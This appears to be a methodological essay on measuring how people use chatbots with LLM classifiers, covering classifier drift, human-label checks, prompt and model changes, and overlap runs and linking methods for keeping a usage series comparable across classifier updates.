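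Sudden events can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than gradual change over time. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) tested existing sentiment classifiers, without retraining them, on 12,279 social media posts. The largest drops in accuracy were 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election, though these classifiers were of an older type than today's prompted models. For a chatbot, the equivalent event is a product launch. Chatterji and colleagues saw a large spike in multimedia requests in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. It makes sense to check recall after each major launch as well as on a fixed schedule.

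A classifier can stay accurate on the categories it was built to recognise while missing new ones. In *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark in which new text categories are added in stages, a frozen model typically stayed above 90% accuracy on the categories it had learned. The benchmark scores known and unknown categories separately for this reason, and a usage team should do the same.

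Good overall agreement can hide an error that changes with the date, and such an error distorts trends. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) had six language models judge temperatures from centuries of German weather descriptions. A general-purpose model could match the best word-counting method on correlation with the climate record. Yet all six models overestimated warmth, and the size of the error depended on the era of the text.

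The stored test set a team uses to check whether its classifier has changed will not reveal any of this. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that results on a fixed set of items change only when the model judging them changes. In the coding example, recall on stored spring conversations would still be 90% in autumn, so the tests have to use new conversations.

### The size of the residual category

The easiest test is to track the share of conversations labelled "other" or "none". If it rises from 3% to 6%, the team should find out what those conversations have in common. A share that stays at 3% is very weak evidence that the classifier still recognises new uses.

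One reason is the forced choice in Handa and colleagues' O*NET step. The standard prompt in *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, also has the model choose the single best option from the list.

Models tend to avoid a residual label even when one is available. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in exam questions with "None of the above" in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. Performance dropped by 30 to 50% across 28 models, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.6% when the option read "Answer not found" and 47.6% when it read "None of the above". A team that rewords its residual label can therefore change the size of that category without any change in use.

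Training can make a model more likely to reject every option, but it can also lower accuracy when one of the options is correct. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model, which raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none" was correct. On questions where "none" was wrong, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% because it also rejected correct answers. The tests used exam questions and models from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

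A test closer to usage data gave an even worse result. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) tested Llama 3 on questions from bank customers and gave it a list covering only a quarter of the kinds of question. The model had to pick a listed kind or answer "unknown", and it was right 23.6% of the time. If all kinds were equally common, a model that never answered "unknown" could have reached about 25%, so Llama 3 probably answered "unknown" far too rarely.

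Confidence scores are not a reliable substitute. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models give outdated answers as confidently as correct ones. In one model, Mistral-7B, a measure of uncertainty scored 0.54 at separating outdated from current facts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.99. This is encouraging for teams using open-weight models, whose internals they can inspect, but the study tested facts that had changed, not new kinds of conversation.

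### Clusters inside each label

Research on customer-service systems often divides the search for new categories into two steps. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) describes these as separating known from unknown requests and then grouping the unknown ones. If models rarely answer "none", the separation fails and most new requests never reach the grouping step. A usage team should therefore cluster the conversations under every label, including labels that show no obvious problems.

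The team runs a bottom-up method such as Clio on the conversations labelled "writing" and compares the clusters with the definition of writing. A cluster named "build and deploy small web applications" would show that the classifier had labelled some of the missing coding conversations as writing. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio in a similar way to find conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed or wrongly flagged. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a team could afford to repeat it every period.

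The team can use the newest available model for this work, because it uses the clusters only to find conversations worth examining, and their sizes do not enter the series. If the frozen model wrote the summaries, it would misinterpret the same product names again. The team should also summarise whole sessions where it can, because clusters built from the last ten messages of an agent session would repeat the classifier's mistake.

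Clio is most likely to miss small uses. To protect privacy, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, so a new use may have to grow for several periods before it appears. A new use can also be scattered among clusters organised by topic. For example, people may delegate whole projects in tax, travel and coding, but none of the resulting clusters would be about delegation. In a test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented transcripts in the right broad category, but that result is weak evidence that it can pick out a small, unfamiliar group.

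### Human labels and recall by date

Only labels from people, or from some other source the team trusts more than the classifier, can provide an actual estimate of recall. The team draws a random sample in every period, has people label it without showing them the classifier's answers, and then compares. With 1,000 conversations per period, the coding example would look like this:

| | Coding, according to people | Of these, labelled "coding" by the classifier | Recall |
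|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Autumn, old form | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Autumn, new form | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Autumn, total | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The standard error of the 20-point fall is about 3.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Splitting the autumn figure by form shows where the problem is, but only if someone has noticed the new form. The labellers should therefore be able to answer "none of these" and briefly describe what they saw, so that they aren't forced, as the model is, to choose one of the listed answers.

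The sample has to include conversations that the classifier placed outside the category being checked. A team that checks only conversations labelled "coding" will learn how many of those labels are wrong, but it won't find the coding conversations that the classifier missed. A sample of 1,000 conversations is also too small for a rare category. If a use makes up 1% of the total, the sample will contain about ten examples, and the difference between catching nine of them and catching seven could easily be chance.

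Violations are rare at Pinterest, so Dobi and colleagues use a separate model's risk score to sample more of the content likely to break a rule, then give those items less weight to compensate. Across three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels. Items with low scores still have some chance of being selected. This matters for a usage series too, because any score designed to find coding is likely to be low for a new form of coding.

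Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly renews its expert-labelled test sets. It normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. For a usage series, a fall in recall would be an equally good reason to apply the correction.

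Other researchers divide the sample that people label by category or date. For *SURGE* (2026), a collection of social media posts labelled by sentiment, people checked 3,000 posts, 200 for each combination of five kinds of event and three sentiments. The model agreed with them on 86.5% of the posts overall but did worst on negative posts about politics, which often contain sarcasm. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that its models overused some labels and underused others, which can distort trends. It also tested a correction based on human labels sampled from each decade.

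Privacy may rule out this test on users' own conversations. Chatterji and colleagues did not read any ChatGPT messages. They compared their classifiers' labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share. WildChat was first described in 2024, and if the conversations they used date from then, the comparison cannot measure recall for uses that appeared in 2025. A team with the same restriction could ask volunteers to donate recent conversations each period. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, but low recall on their conversations would still be a warning.

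### A newer model on a small sample

A team can also run a newer model on perhaps 2,000 recent conversations, with the same prompt, label set and text, and look at where the two models disagree. This sample can be far smaller than a full overlap run because it is meant to find conversations worth examining, not to join two series. If 2% of labels usually differ between runs, about 40 of the 2,000 would differ through noise alone. Lopsided disagreements are more informative. If the newer model moves 70 conversations from "writing" to "coding" and only 5 the other way, the old model has probably missed something.

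The same sample can help identify the cause if the team changes one thing at a time. If a newer model corrects the labels using the same inputs, the old model probably lacked some knowledge. If the labels change only when the model receives the full session, the cut-off text was the cause. If the model proposes a new category when the prompt allows it, the label set may have a gap. None of these results proves that the newer model is right, so someone still has to judge a selection of the cases.

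The main weakness of comparing the frozen classifier with a newer model is that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, and two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of their errors. Suppose the frozen classifier mislabels 100 conversations and the newer model gets half of them right. At the 60% rate, the two would give the same wrong label to 30 of the remaining 50, and the comparison would miss those 30. A model from a different developer is therefore usually a better choice than the frozen model's successor, though it too will miss some errors.

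Adding more models helps to find doubtful cases but not necessarily to settle them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A single label that differs from the rest can therefore be a good reason for a usage team to look at a conversation, even if the majority label matches the frozen classifier's.

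### When the human labels drift

All of these checks rely on human labellers at some point, and their standards can change too. A labeller who has spent a year reading agent sessions may apply "coding" more broadly than before. The classifier's recall could then appear to fall even though only the labellers' standard had changed.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured such a change in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can prefer one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. They analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose among the same voters over time, and people who joined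 later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so neither keeping the same labellers nor hiring new ones would solve the problem.

Those votes are judgements of quality, and the rise is consistent with a standard that goes up as AI improves. Decisions about whether a conversation is about debugging should be less vulnerable to this. Labels for how well the chatbot did, or how much it decided on its own, are closer to what Chen and colleagues studied. They also found that choices between the two answers stayed stable in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner. Labellers may therefore be more consistent when choosing the better of two labels for a conversation than when deciding whether one label fits well enough.

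Chen and colleagues used votes on other, unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month. Correcting for this reduced the average rise for a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A usage team can measure drift in its labellers in a similar way by mixing old conversations into each new batch without telling the labellers which are which.

Suppose that in spring the labellers marked 40 of 200 stored conversations as coding, and the classifier caught 36 of them, a recall of 90%. In autumn the labellers mark the same 40 and 8 more. The classifier's answers have not changed, and it missed all 8, so its recall on the old conversations is now 36 out of 48, or 75%. This can be compared with its recall on the new conversations, because the same people judged both sets by the same standard. If recall on the new conversations is also about 75%, the change in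 labelling explains the whole fall from 90%. If it is 55%, the new conversations are harder for the classifier, and its recall on them is 20 points lower.

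## Updating the classifier: what to change, when, and what it does to the series

Suppose those checks show that the classifier now finds only 55% of the coding in recent conversations. If the team keeps it anyway, readers can compare each edition with the last, but every edition will miss nearly half of the coding because the category no longer matches what people do. The consistency will also make the series look more reliable than it is.

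A break in the series is also easier to deal with than an unnoticed gap. A team that changes its classifier knows the date of the change and can measure the effect by running both versions on the same conversations. But if the classifier counts a new use as "writing", neither the team nor its readers know there is anything to correct.

Updating the classifier at every edition puts a break between every pair of neighbouring points in the series. Whether an update is worth a break depends on how much accuracy it adds and which part of the classifier has to change.

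### Whether newer models label more accurately

People often assume that a newer model will label better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from political science to 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. The three authors labelled the same texts, 100 per task, using the same instructions, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

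On the seven tasks where the human labellers agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the labellers' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent medium-sized and large models perform similarly.

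The comparison should have favoured the newer models, because the four oldest were all small. A team that replaces a competent model with its successor may therefore not gain much. But the test could easily have missed a real improvement, because even a much better model can't agree closely with everyone when people disagree about the right label.

Newer models had a clearer advantage when the instructions were complicated. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote fuller definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, several to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse. A team with long label definitions therefore has more to gain from a stronger model than a team with a short list of obvious labels.

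A larger model isn't always better either. In *Op-Fed* (2025), a test on transcripts of the US central bank's policy meetings, GPT-5 correctly judged whether a sentence expressed an opinion 72% of the time, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 75%. People scored between 85% and 95%. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) compared 48 models and found that Google's Gemini family did best, with large open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek not far behind. It grouped versions into families, so the ranking can help a team choose a replacement but not decide whether the latest version is worth a break in the series.

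A new model can also perform badly with a prompt carried over from an older model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether each of 154 contract clauses was a promise not to sue. About half were. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, it answered yes for 98.7% of the clauses and classified 53.9% correctly. Without the examples, it answered yes for 45.5% and classified 92.9% correctly. If these clauses had been a category in a usage series, the first prompt would have roughly doubled the category's published share.

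The most predictable benefit of a newer model is that its training data includes more recent words and products. The team has to test whether the model also applies the labels better, using the team's own human-labelled conversations and the prompt it intends to use.

### Adding a question or splitting a label

The least disruptive update adds a second classifier and leaves the old one unchanged. A team that wants to know how often people hand whole projects to the chatbot could have the new classifier answer a separate yes-or-no question about each conversation. All the old shares stay comparable over time because the old classifier still receives the same text and instructions.

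Appel and colleagues added nine classifiers to the Economic Index to estimate things such as how long a task would take a person and whether Claude succeeded. They compared candidate classifiers with a human researcher's ratings and discarded those that performed badly. For task success, a simple classifier came closer to the human ratings than a complex one.

The new question has to go in a separate request, because adding it to the existing prompt, though cheaper, may change the answers to the old question. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues list this kind of spillover as a common fault in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) and suggest testing for it by asking the questions both together and separately.

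Splitting a label is almost as safe if the team does it in two steps. To divide "coding" into short requests and whole projects, the team first labels every conversation with the old classifier, then uses a second prompt to sort only those labelled "coding". The two parts add up to the old share, so the total for coding and the shares of all the other labels remain comparable.

A two-step split can't find conversations that the first step missed. In the earlier example, the classifier caught 18 of the 20 percentage points of short requests but only 3 of the 10 percentage points of whole projects. The split would therefore put whole projects at 3% when the true figure was 10%.

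The team could instead replace "coding" in the original list with two new labels. With "whole software projects" as an option, the model might recognise 8 of the 10 points, and the two labels would add up to 26%. That is closer to the truth than 21%, but neither the coding total nor the shares of the labels that lost those 5 points would be comparable with earlier editions.

### Adding a label that draws from several others

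Some new uses cut across the existing list. Suppose a team adds the label "delegated projects" and runs the old and new lists on the same conversations, with these invented results:

| Label | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 21% | 17% |
| Writing | 30% | 26% |
| Finding information | 25% | 24% |
| Everything else | 24% | 24% |
| Delegated projects | – | 9% |

If the team published the first column in spring and the second in autumn, coding would seem to have fallen by four points. "Everything else" is the only single label that is still comparable, and the team knows this only because it ran both lists. The combined share of the first three labels and the new one is also comparable, at 76% under either list, but it is too broad to be very useful.

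A separate question would often work better than a new label here. Delegation describes how people work with the chatbot, while coding and writing describe what they work on, so a conversation can count as both "coding" and "delegated" without reducing either measure. A new label makes more sense for a new subject, such as shopping on the user's behalf, which the old categories had included by accident.

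### Why a change of wording moves shares

Rewriting the prompt can change every share, even if the list of labels stays the same. Different wording slightly changes the probabilities the model gives to the labels, which is enough to change its choice when two labels are nearly tied. For instance, a request to tidy up the comments in a program might be almost equally likely to count as coding or writing.

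Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt altered labels more often on texts that people also disagreed about. If the new wording favours coding, ambiguous conversations will mostly move towards that label, so the changes won't cancel out as random variation does.

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measured how much a prompt's wording alone can affect accuracy. He wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, each asking a model to sort 500 questions into six types according to the answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6%, with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question", to 80.8%, with one that began "Examine the meaning of the question". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling can't explain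 the differences.

For the effect on a category's share, *Safety-Flag* (2026) is more useful, because it reports false alarms and misses separately for models that decide whether to flag a text. In one test, the only change was to exchange the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On a set of ethics questions, the false-alarm rate of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, fell from 26% to 4%, and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. If 20% of texts truly belonged in the flagged category, the formula for the measured share would give:

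original letters: 0.94 × 20% + 0.26 × 80% = 39.6%

letters exchanged: 0.54 × 20% + 0.04 × 80% = 14%

This is an extreme case with a small, older model. Rewording the instructions without changing the letters raised that model's false alarms only from 26% to 30%. But the GPT-5.4 result shows that a recent, capable model can also be very sensitive to the form of a prompt.

More specific prompts often help. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared bare prompts with prompts that stated the task and the possible labels. When Llama 3.1 8B classified sentiment, the fuller prompts raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 85.4% and reduced the standard deviation between prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. But they did worse than the bare prompts on news topics. Adding two examples per label removed much of the remaining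 variation, the opposite of what happened when GPT-5.4 classified legal clauses. A team should therefore test examples before adding them, and again when it changes the model.

Liu's remedy was to run several prompts and take the majority label. With ten prompts, the standard deviation of agreement between runs fell by 90% and accuracy rose by about 9%. Ten prompts cost ten times as much as one, but a later change to any one prompt would affect the series less.

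Rewriting a category's definition can change the labels less than the team intends. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions of labels in three sets of political texts and found that models rarely followed the new definitions. If a team keeps the name "coding" but redefines it to exclude spreadsheet formulas, the model may go on counting formulas as coding. Nakamura and colleagues improved agreement by clarifying a definition, so a clarification may work better than a definition that conflicts with the label's name. When a category's meaning changes, changing its name as well is safer.

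Routine revisions may have small effects. For *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), researchers had a model label 250 texts per task, reviewed the roughly 50 cases where it disagreed with people, and rewrote the prompt. The improvement was generally small. But nobody can tell from reading two prompts whether the difference between them will matter, so after a rewrite the team can't assume that any share is comparable with earlier ones until it has measured the effect. Broad categories with clear boundaries should change least.

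### Replacing the model or the label set

A new model can also change every share, and its effects are harder to predict. After rewriting a sentence about spreadsheets, a team would know to check spreadsheet conversations, but a new model may treat any category differently. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that behaviour can change abruptly even when developers only add training data from similar sources, so a small change in version number doesn't guarantee a small effect.

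Camuffo and colleagues asked six AI models, 20 times each, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer only 35% of the time. Two Google models agreed 75% of the time and two OpenAI models 90%. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the test used only one pair of texts. It also asked for an opinion, so models should agree much more often on whether a conversation concerns debugging. Appel and colleagues moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two editions of the Index and describe the effects of changing models as "modest", without giving a figure.

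Some evidence suggests that the model matters more than the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues collected 13 million labels from 18 models and tested when labeling errors led to wrong research conclusions. The task accounted for 21% of the explained variation, the model's accuracy for 8% and prompt design for less than 1%. These are averages, and a single unlucky choice of prompt can still distort the results more than a change of model.

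Replacing the label set is the most disruptive change, because the old categories may have no counterparts in the new list. If a team replaces "coding", "writing" and "finding information" with "answers", "documents", "programs" and "completed errands", a conversation in which Claude explains a line of code moves from "coding" to "answers", and one in which it writes a user manual moves from "writing" to "documents". The team can't continue the series for any old category, even by adding new categories together.

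Even a label that appears in both the old and new lists may cover different conversations in each, because the model's choice depends on which other labels are available. For example, "writing" will have a larger share if the list has no "translation" label. To continue the old series, the team has to keep running the old classifier alongside the new one.

### When to update

Updating on a fixed schedule, such as every January, tells readers when to expect a break and prevents the team from choosing a convenient date. Judging by the Claude Sonnet models, a yearly update would usually come before the model is retired, but only just. However, the date doesn't depend on whether the classifier needs replacing. In January the team may replace a classifier that still works well, then keep the new one when it starts missing a major new use in February.

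A team can test the classifier on a schedule without updating it each time. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns models that judge search results, recommends repeating validation regularly with newer versions. For a usage series, this would mean checking the current classifier and a possible replacement against fresh human labels every period, and switching only if the difference justified a break in the series.

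Updating the classifier when there is evidence of missed uses addresses the problem as it appears, but it tends to break the series at inconvenient times. New uses often arrive with a product launch, and readers will want to compare the months before and after it. If the team updates the classifier that same quarter, the effects of the launch and the update will be hard to separate. The improvements can also be uneven. If the team looks hardest for missed coding because coding interests its readers, recall will improve for coding and stay low elsewhere, and coding will appear to grow faster than other uses.

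A model's retirement at least sets a switch date that the team didn't choose. But the team may have only about 60 days to find a replacement, test it and run it alongside the old classifier, and it has to switch even if no available model does better. Keeping a tested replacement ready makes this much less of a problem.

For one-off studies, Nakamura and colleagues recommend choosing models by pilot tests instead of fixing a model or prompt, because capabilities change quickly. Choosing again for every edition of a series would create many breaks. A reasonable compromise is to test every period, update about once a year, and allow an earlier update if recall falls below a stated level or the provider announces that it will retire the model. It also makes sense to save up improvements, since changing the prompt and the model in the same edition creates one break instead of two.

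### Choosing the date after seeing the results

Suppose a company's old classifier labelled 40% of conversations as delegated work in spring and 38% in autumn. A new classifier labels 43% of the same autumn conversations as delegated work. The company could report a three-point rise by switching now or a two-point fall by waiting until the next edition, and it could easily defend either decision in a note on methods.

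Baumann and colleagues found that, by choosing among 18 models and a handful of prompts for each task, a researcher could obtain a statistically significant difference between two groups of texts in 94.4% of the cases where none existed. Where there was a real difference, the researcher could reverse its direction in 68.3% of cases. Even without this selection, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and small models about half the time.

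In those tests, the same classifier labelled both groups. A team that updates between editions uses one classifier for spring and another for autumn, so its choices can influence the result even more. A large sample does not prevent this, because with a million conversations even a small classifier effect will be statistically significant.

A team can bias the series without meaning to. If measured coding use falls unexpectedly, the team is likely to look for coding conversations that the classifier missed, find some and update the classifier. Probably nobody will look for errors if coding use rises as expected. After several years of this, the series will have moved towards what the team already believed.

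The team should publish its rule for replacing the classifier before labelling the new data, so that the new edition's percentages can't influence the decision. The rule might state that the team will replace the classifier if recall for any of the five largest categories falls below 80% in a sample of 1,000 human-labelled conversations, or if the provider announces that it will retire the model. It should also state how the team will choose the replacement, for instance by accuracy on human-labelled conversations from the previous period, and which edition will first use it.

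Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register these choices in advance and report every combination of model and prompt they tried. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), for example, the researchers filed an analysis plan, recorded the model version behind each result, and marked the systems they added after filing the plan.

Outsiders still can't check whether a company looked at its private results before it wrote the rule, so a rule is more convincing if the company publishes it well before the period it covers. The team writing the rule won't foresee every product launch. If it needs to make an unplanned update, it can say so and also publish the old classifier's results for that edition.

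## Running the old and new classifiers together and joining their results

To publish the old classifier's results alongside the new ones, a team has to run both classifiers on the same conversations. The conversations in this overlap run are identical, so any difference between the results, apart from a little random variation between runs, comes from the classifiers and is called the classifier effect.

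Take an invented series on writing. In spring the old classifier labelled 30% of conversations as writing. In autumn the company switched to a new classifier, which gave 37%, so writing appears to have grown by 7 points. But the team also ran the old classifier on the autumn conversations and got 33%. The apparent rise therefore has two parts:

change in usage: 33% − 30% = 3 points

classifier effect: 37% − 33% = 4 points

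This was a carry-forward run, because the team applied the old classifier to new conversations. Anthropic has made this kind of comparison with an older model for its Economic Index. A backcast applies the new classifier to old conversations.

### Why the two runs can give different answers

Suppose the team also ran a backcast, and the new classifier labelled 32% of the spring conversations as writing.

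| | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| New classifier | 32% | 37% | 5 points |
| Classifier effect | 2 points | 4 points | 2 points |

The apparent rise of 7 points now splits into 5 points of usage and 2 points of classifier effect. Nobody has made a mistake. Both splits add up to 7, and the team computed both trends correctly. The reason they differ becomes visible when the team counts which classifier labelled each conversation as writing:

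| Labelled as writing by | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 26% | 29% |
| The old one only | 4% | 4% |
| The new one only | 6% | 8% |

Both classifiers detect the three-point rise in the top row. The new one also detects a two-point rise among conversations that the old one puts in other categories. These might be reports that an agent drafts at the end of a long research task, which the old classifier labels "finding information". In that case, the old trend measures writing as the company used to count it, while the new trend also includes the agents' reports.

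The overlap run can't show which trend is more accurate. If people who read a sample agree that the agents' reports count as writing, the five-point rise is the better figure. If they disagree, the new classifier is mislabelling a kind of conversation that is growing, so its trend is too steep.

The trends can also differ when nothing about the conversations is new, because a classifier with higher recall detects more of any real change. In the earlier debugging example, a recall of 90% instead of 80% would have raised the measured growth from 7.6 points to 8.6.

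A team that wants a single split could average the two, which gives 4 points for usage and 3 for the classifier effect. But the average hides that the gap between the classifiers doubled in half a year, which is the most useful result in the table.

### What each run needs

A carry-forward run needs the old model, so the team has to finish it before the provider retires the model. A backcast needs the old conversations, which may be gone because users deleted them or the company's privacy rules required their deletion. The team should start with whichever run will become impossible sooner.

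Partial deletion is harder to notice than complete deletion. If a third of the spring conversations have been deleted, the rest may not be typical of spring, because people are probably quicker to delete some kinds of conversation than others. A team that kept the old classifier's label for each conversation can check this. If the old classifier labelled 30% of the full sample as writing but only 27% of the remaining conversations, the backcast describes a different mix of use from the one the company published. The team should still compare the two classifiers on the remaining conversations, but it shouldn't present the result as the spring figure.

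Statistical offices face the same choice when they change a survey. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017) write in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* that reprocessing existing records is enough if those records contain everything the new method needs. Otherwise, the office has to collect data with both the old and new methods for a while. Most updates to a usage classifier require only reprocessing. But if a new classifier works from whole sessions and the team stored only summaries or the last ten messages, the team can't make a backcast. It can still make a carry-forward run if it saves new conversations in a form that both classifiers can use.

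Skipping the overlap altogether can be embarrassing. In 2005 Statistics Netherlands replaced its survey of crime victims with a cheaper one and had no money to run the two side by side. The estimated number of offences jumped while the government was pursuing a strong policing policy to reduce crime. The office later had to use a statistical model of the series to estimate how much of the jump came from the new method. For the next redesign, in 2008, it ran both surveys together, with about 6,500 respondents answering the new one and 19,000 the old one.

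Such a model estimates any sudden step in the series at the date of the change, assuming that real behaviour changed more smoothly. van den Brakel and colleagues point out that its estimates change as data for new periods are added, and that nobody can set their precision in advance. The model is a poor substitute for an overlap run in a usage series, because the series may have only a few editions and the model could not separate the effect of a product launch near the switch from the effect of the new classifier.

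### How many conversations to classify twice

An overlap run doesn't have to cover the whole sample. If the team draws 10,000 of the autumn conversations at random, the new classifier alone labels 8% of them as writing and the old one alone labels 4%. The effect is the difference, 4 points. Its standard error, with *b* and *c* for those two shares and *n* for the number of conversations, is:

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n] = √[(0.08 + 0.04 − 0.0016) ÷ 10,000] ≈ 0.34 points

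The true effect on all the autumn conversations is therefore probably between 3.3 and 4.7 points. The standard error is 0.34 points because both classifiers ran on the same conversations. With a separate random sample of 10,000 for each, it would be 0.67 points, and the team would need nearly four times as many conversations to bring it back down to 0.34.

In this example, 12% of the labels differ but the share moves by only 4 points, because some conversations leave the category while others join it. Readers who only want the trend in writing conversations can ignore this, but it matters to researchers who use individual labels or study one country or group of users, where the changes may not cancel out in the same way. The team should therefore publish both numbers. It should also run each classifier twice on part of the sample, because some of the 12% will be ordinary variation between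 runs.

Rare categories need far more conversations. If the new classifier moves 0.3% of conversations into a category and 0.2% out of it, the category's share rises by 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error is 0.07 points, so the team could hardly tell the effect from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take about 125,000 conversations.

Errors also build up over several updates. If a team replaces its classifier four times and measures each effect on a fresh sample of 10,000, the four errors are independent, and the standard error of the whole chain is twice that of one link, or just under 0.7 points. A change of one point between the first edition and the last could then easily be due to chance. The usage figures, from samples of a million conversations, would have a standard error of less than 0.1 points, so most of the sampling error in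 the series would come from the links.

### Converting results from one basis to the other

Once the old model is no longer available, the team can only estimate the results it would have produced. Linking means using the effect measured in an overlap run to convert later results to the old basis, or earlier results to the new one.

If the new classifier labels 40% of conversations as writing a year later, the simplest link subtracts the 4-point effect and gives 36%. A ratio link multiplies by 33/37 and gives 35.7%. An odds link uses the odds of writing, which are its share divided by the share of everything else. Those odds were 0.493 under the old classifier and 0.587 under the new one, so the link multiplies the new odds by 0.839. A 40% share has odds of 0.667, which become 0.559 on the old basis, or a share of 35.9%.

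van den Brakel and colleagues describe all three, along with a fourth method that scales the difference by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share being converted, so that the adjustment shrinks towards either end of the range. The methods agree closely near the level at which the team measured the effect and diverge far away from it:

| New classifier's result | Difference | Ratio | Scaled difference | Odds |
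|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 35.7% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| 3% | −1% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The difference method gives an impossible −1% for a small share, and the ratio method can fail for large ones, converting an old result of 95% to 106.5% on the new basis. Linking by odds always keeps shares between 0% and 100%, so it is a sensible default, but it can produce enormous adjustments. If the old classifier gave 0.1% and the new one 0.4% when a category was new, and the new classifier later gives 40%, the odds link would put the old-basis share at about 14%. The gap between the two would have grown from 0.3 points to 26, which is too large an adjustment to trust.

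Ratio links also create a small bookkeeping problem, because they don't keep the categories adding up to 100%. If the new classifier gives 40% for writing and 60% for everything else, the ratio links produce old-basis shares that add up to 99.5%, and the team has to rescale them. Linking by differences keeps the total at 100%, because every point that one label gains another loses.

These formulas all assume that the classifier effect stays the same, and that assumption matters more than the choice of formula. In the example, the team can test it because the backcast shows that the new classifier gives 32% for spring. Applying the autumn effect to the old classifier's 30% gives 34% by difference, 33.6% by ratio and 33.8% by odds. These results are within half a point of one another, but all are around 2 points too high because the effect in spring was only half as large as in autumn.

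Using a more detailed link, a transition table, doesn't help. The table shows what proportion of the conversations with each old label gets each new one. In autumn, the new classifier kept the "writing" label on 88% of the conversations that already had it and added it to 12% of the rest. Applying those proportions to the spring results gives 34.7%, which is even further off.

Van den Brakel and colleagues write that a constant effect is often unrealistic over longer periods, and give the classification of industries as an example. Countries adopt a new list of industries because the economy has changed, so the relation between the old and new lists must have been changing too. UNECE (2006), the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes the simplest way to extend a new series backwards, which is to apply the old series' growth rates to the new data. For a single step, this is the same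 as the ratio link. UNECE calls the method unsatisfactory, though it acknowledges the appeal of "quick-and-dirty solutions".

A team that still has conversations from several past periods can do better by running the new classifier on a sample of two or three thousand from each. The results would show whether the effect has been growing, and the team could then use a different link for each period.

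### Death certificates coded twice

The United States has used overlap runs for decades in its statistics on causes of death. Coders assign each death to a category in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the country switched from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999. To measure the effect of the switch, the National Center for Health Statistics ran what this report calls a backcast. It recoded deaths from 1996 under ICD-10 that it had already coded under ICD-9.

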